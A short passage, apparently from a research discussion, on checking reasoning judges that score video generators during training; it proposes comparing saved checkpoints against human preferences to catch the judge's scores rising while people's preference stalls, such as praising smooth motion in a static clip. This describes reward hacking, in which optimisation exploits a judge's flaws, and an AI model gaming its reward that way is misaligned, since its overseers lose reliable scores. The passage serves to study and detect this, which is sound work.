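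None of these experiments tracks both human ratings and a reasoning judge's scores during a video generator's training. Yang and colleagues had people compare finished generators, while the generators trained with DeScore and RewardVerse have only automatic scores. Researchers could save copies of a generator at regular intervals and have people compare each copy's videos with the original's, without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores kept rising after people's preference for the new videos had levelled off or reversed, its rationales might show what had gone wrong. For example, the judge might be praising smooth movement in a clip where nothing moves.
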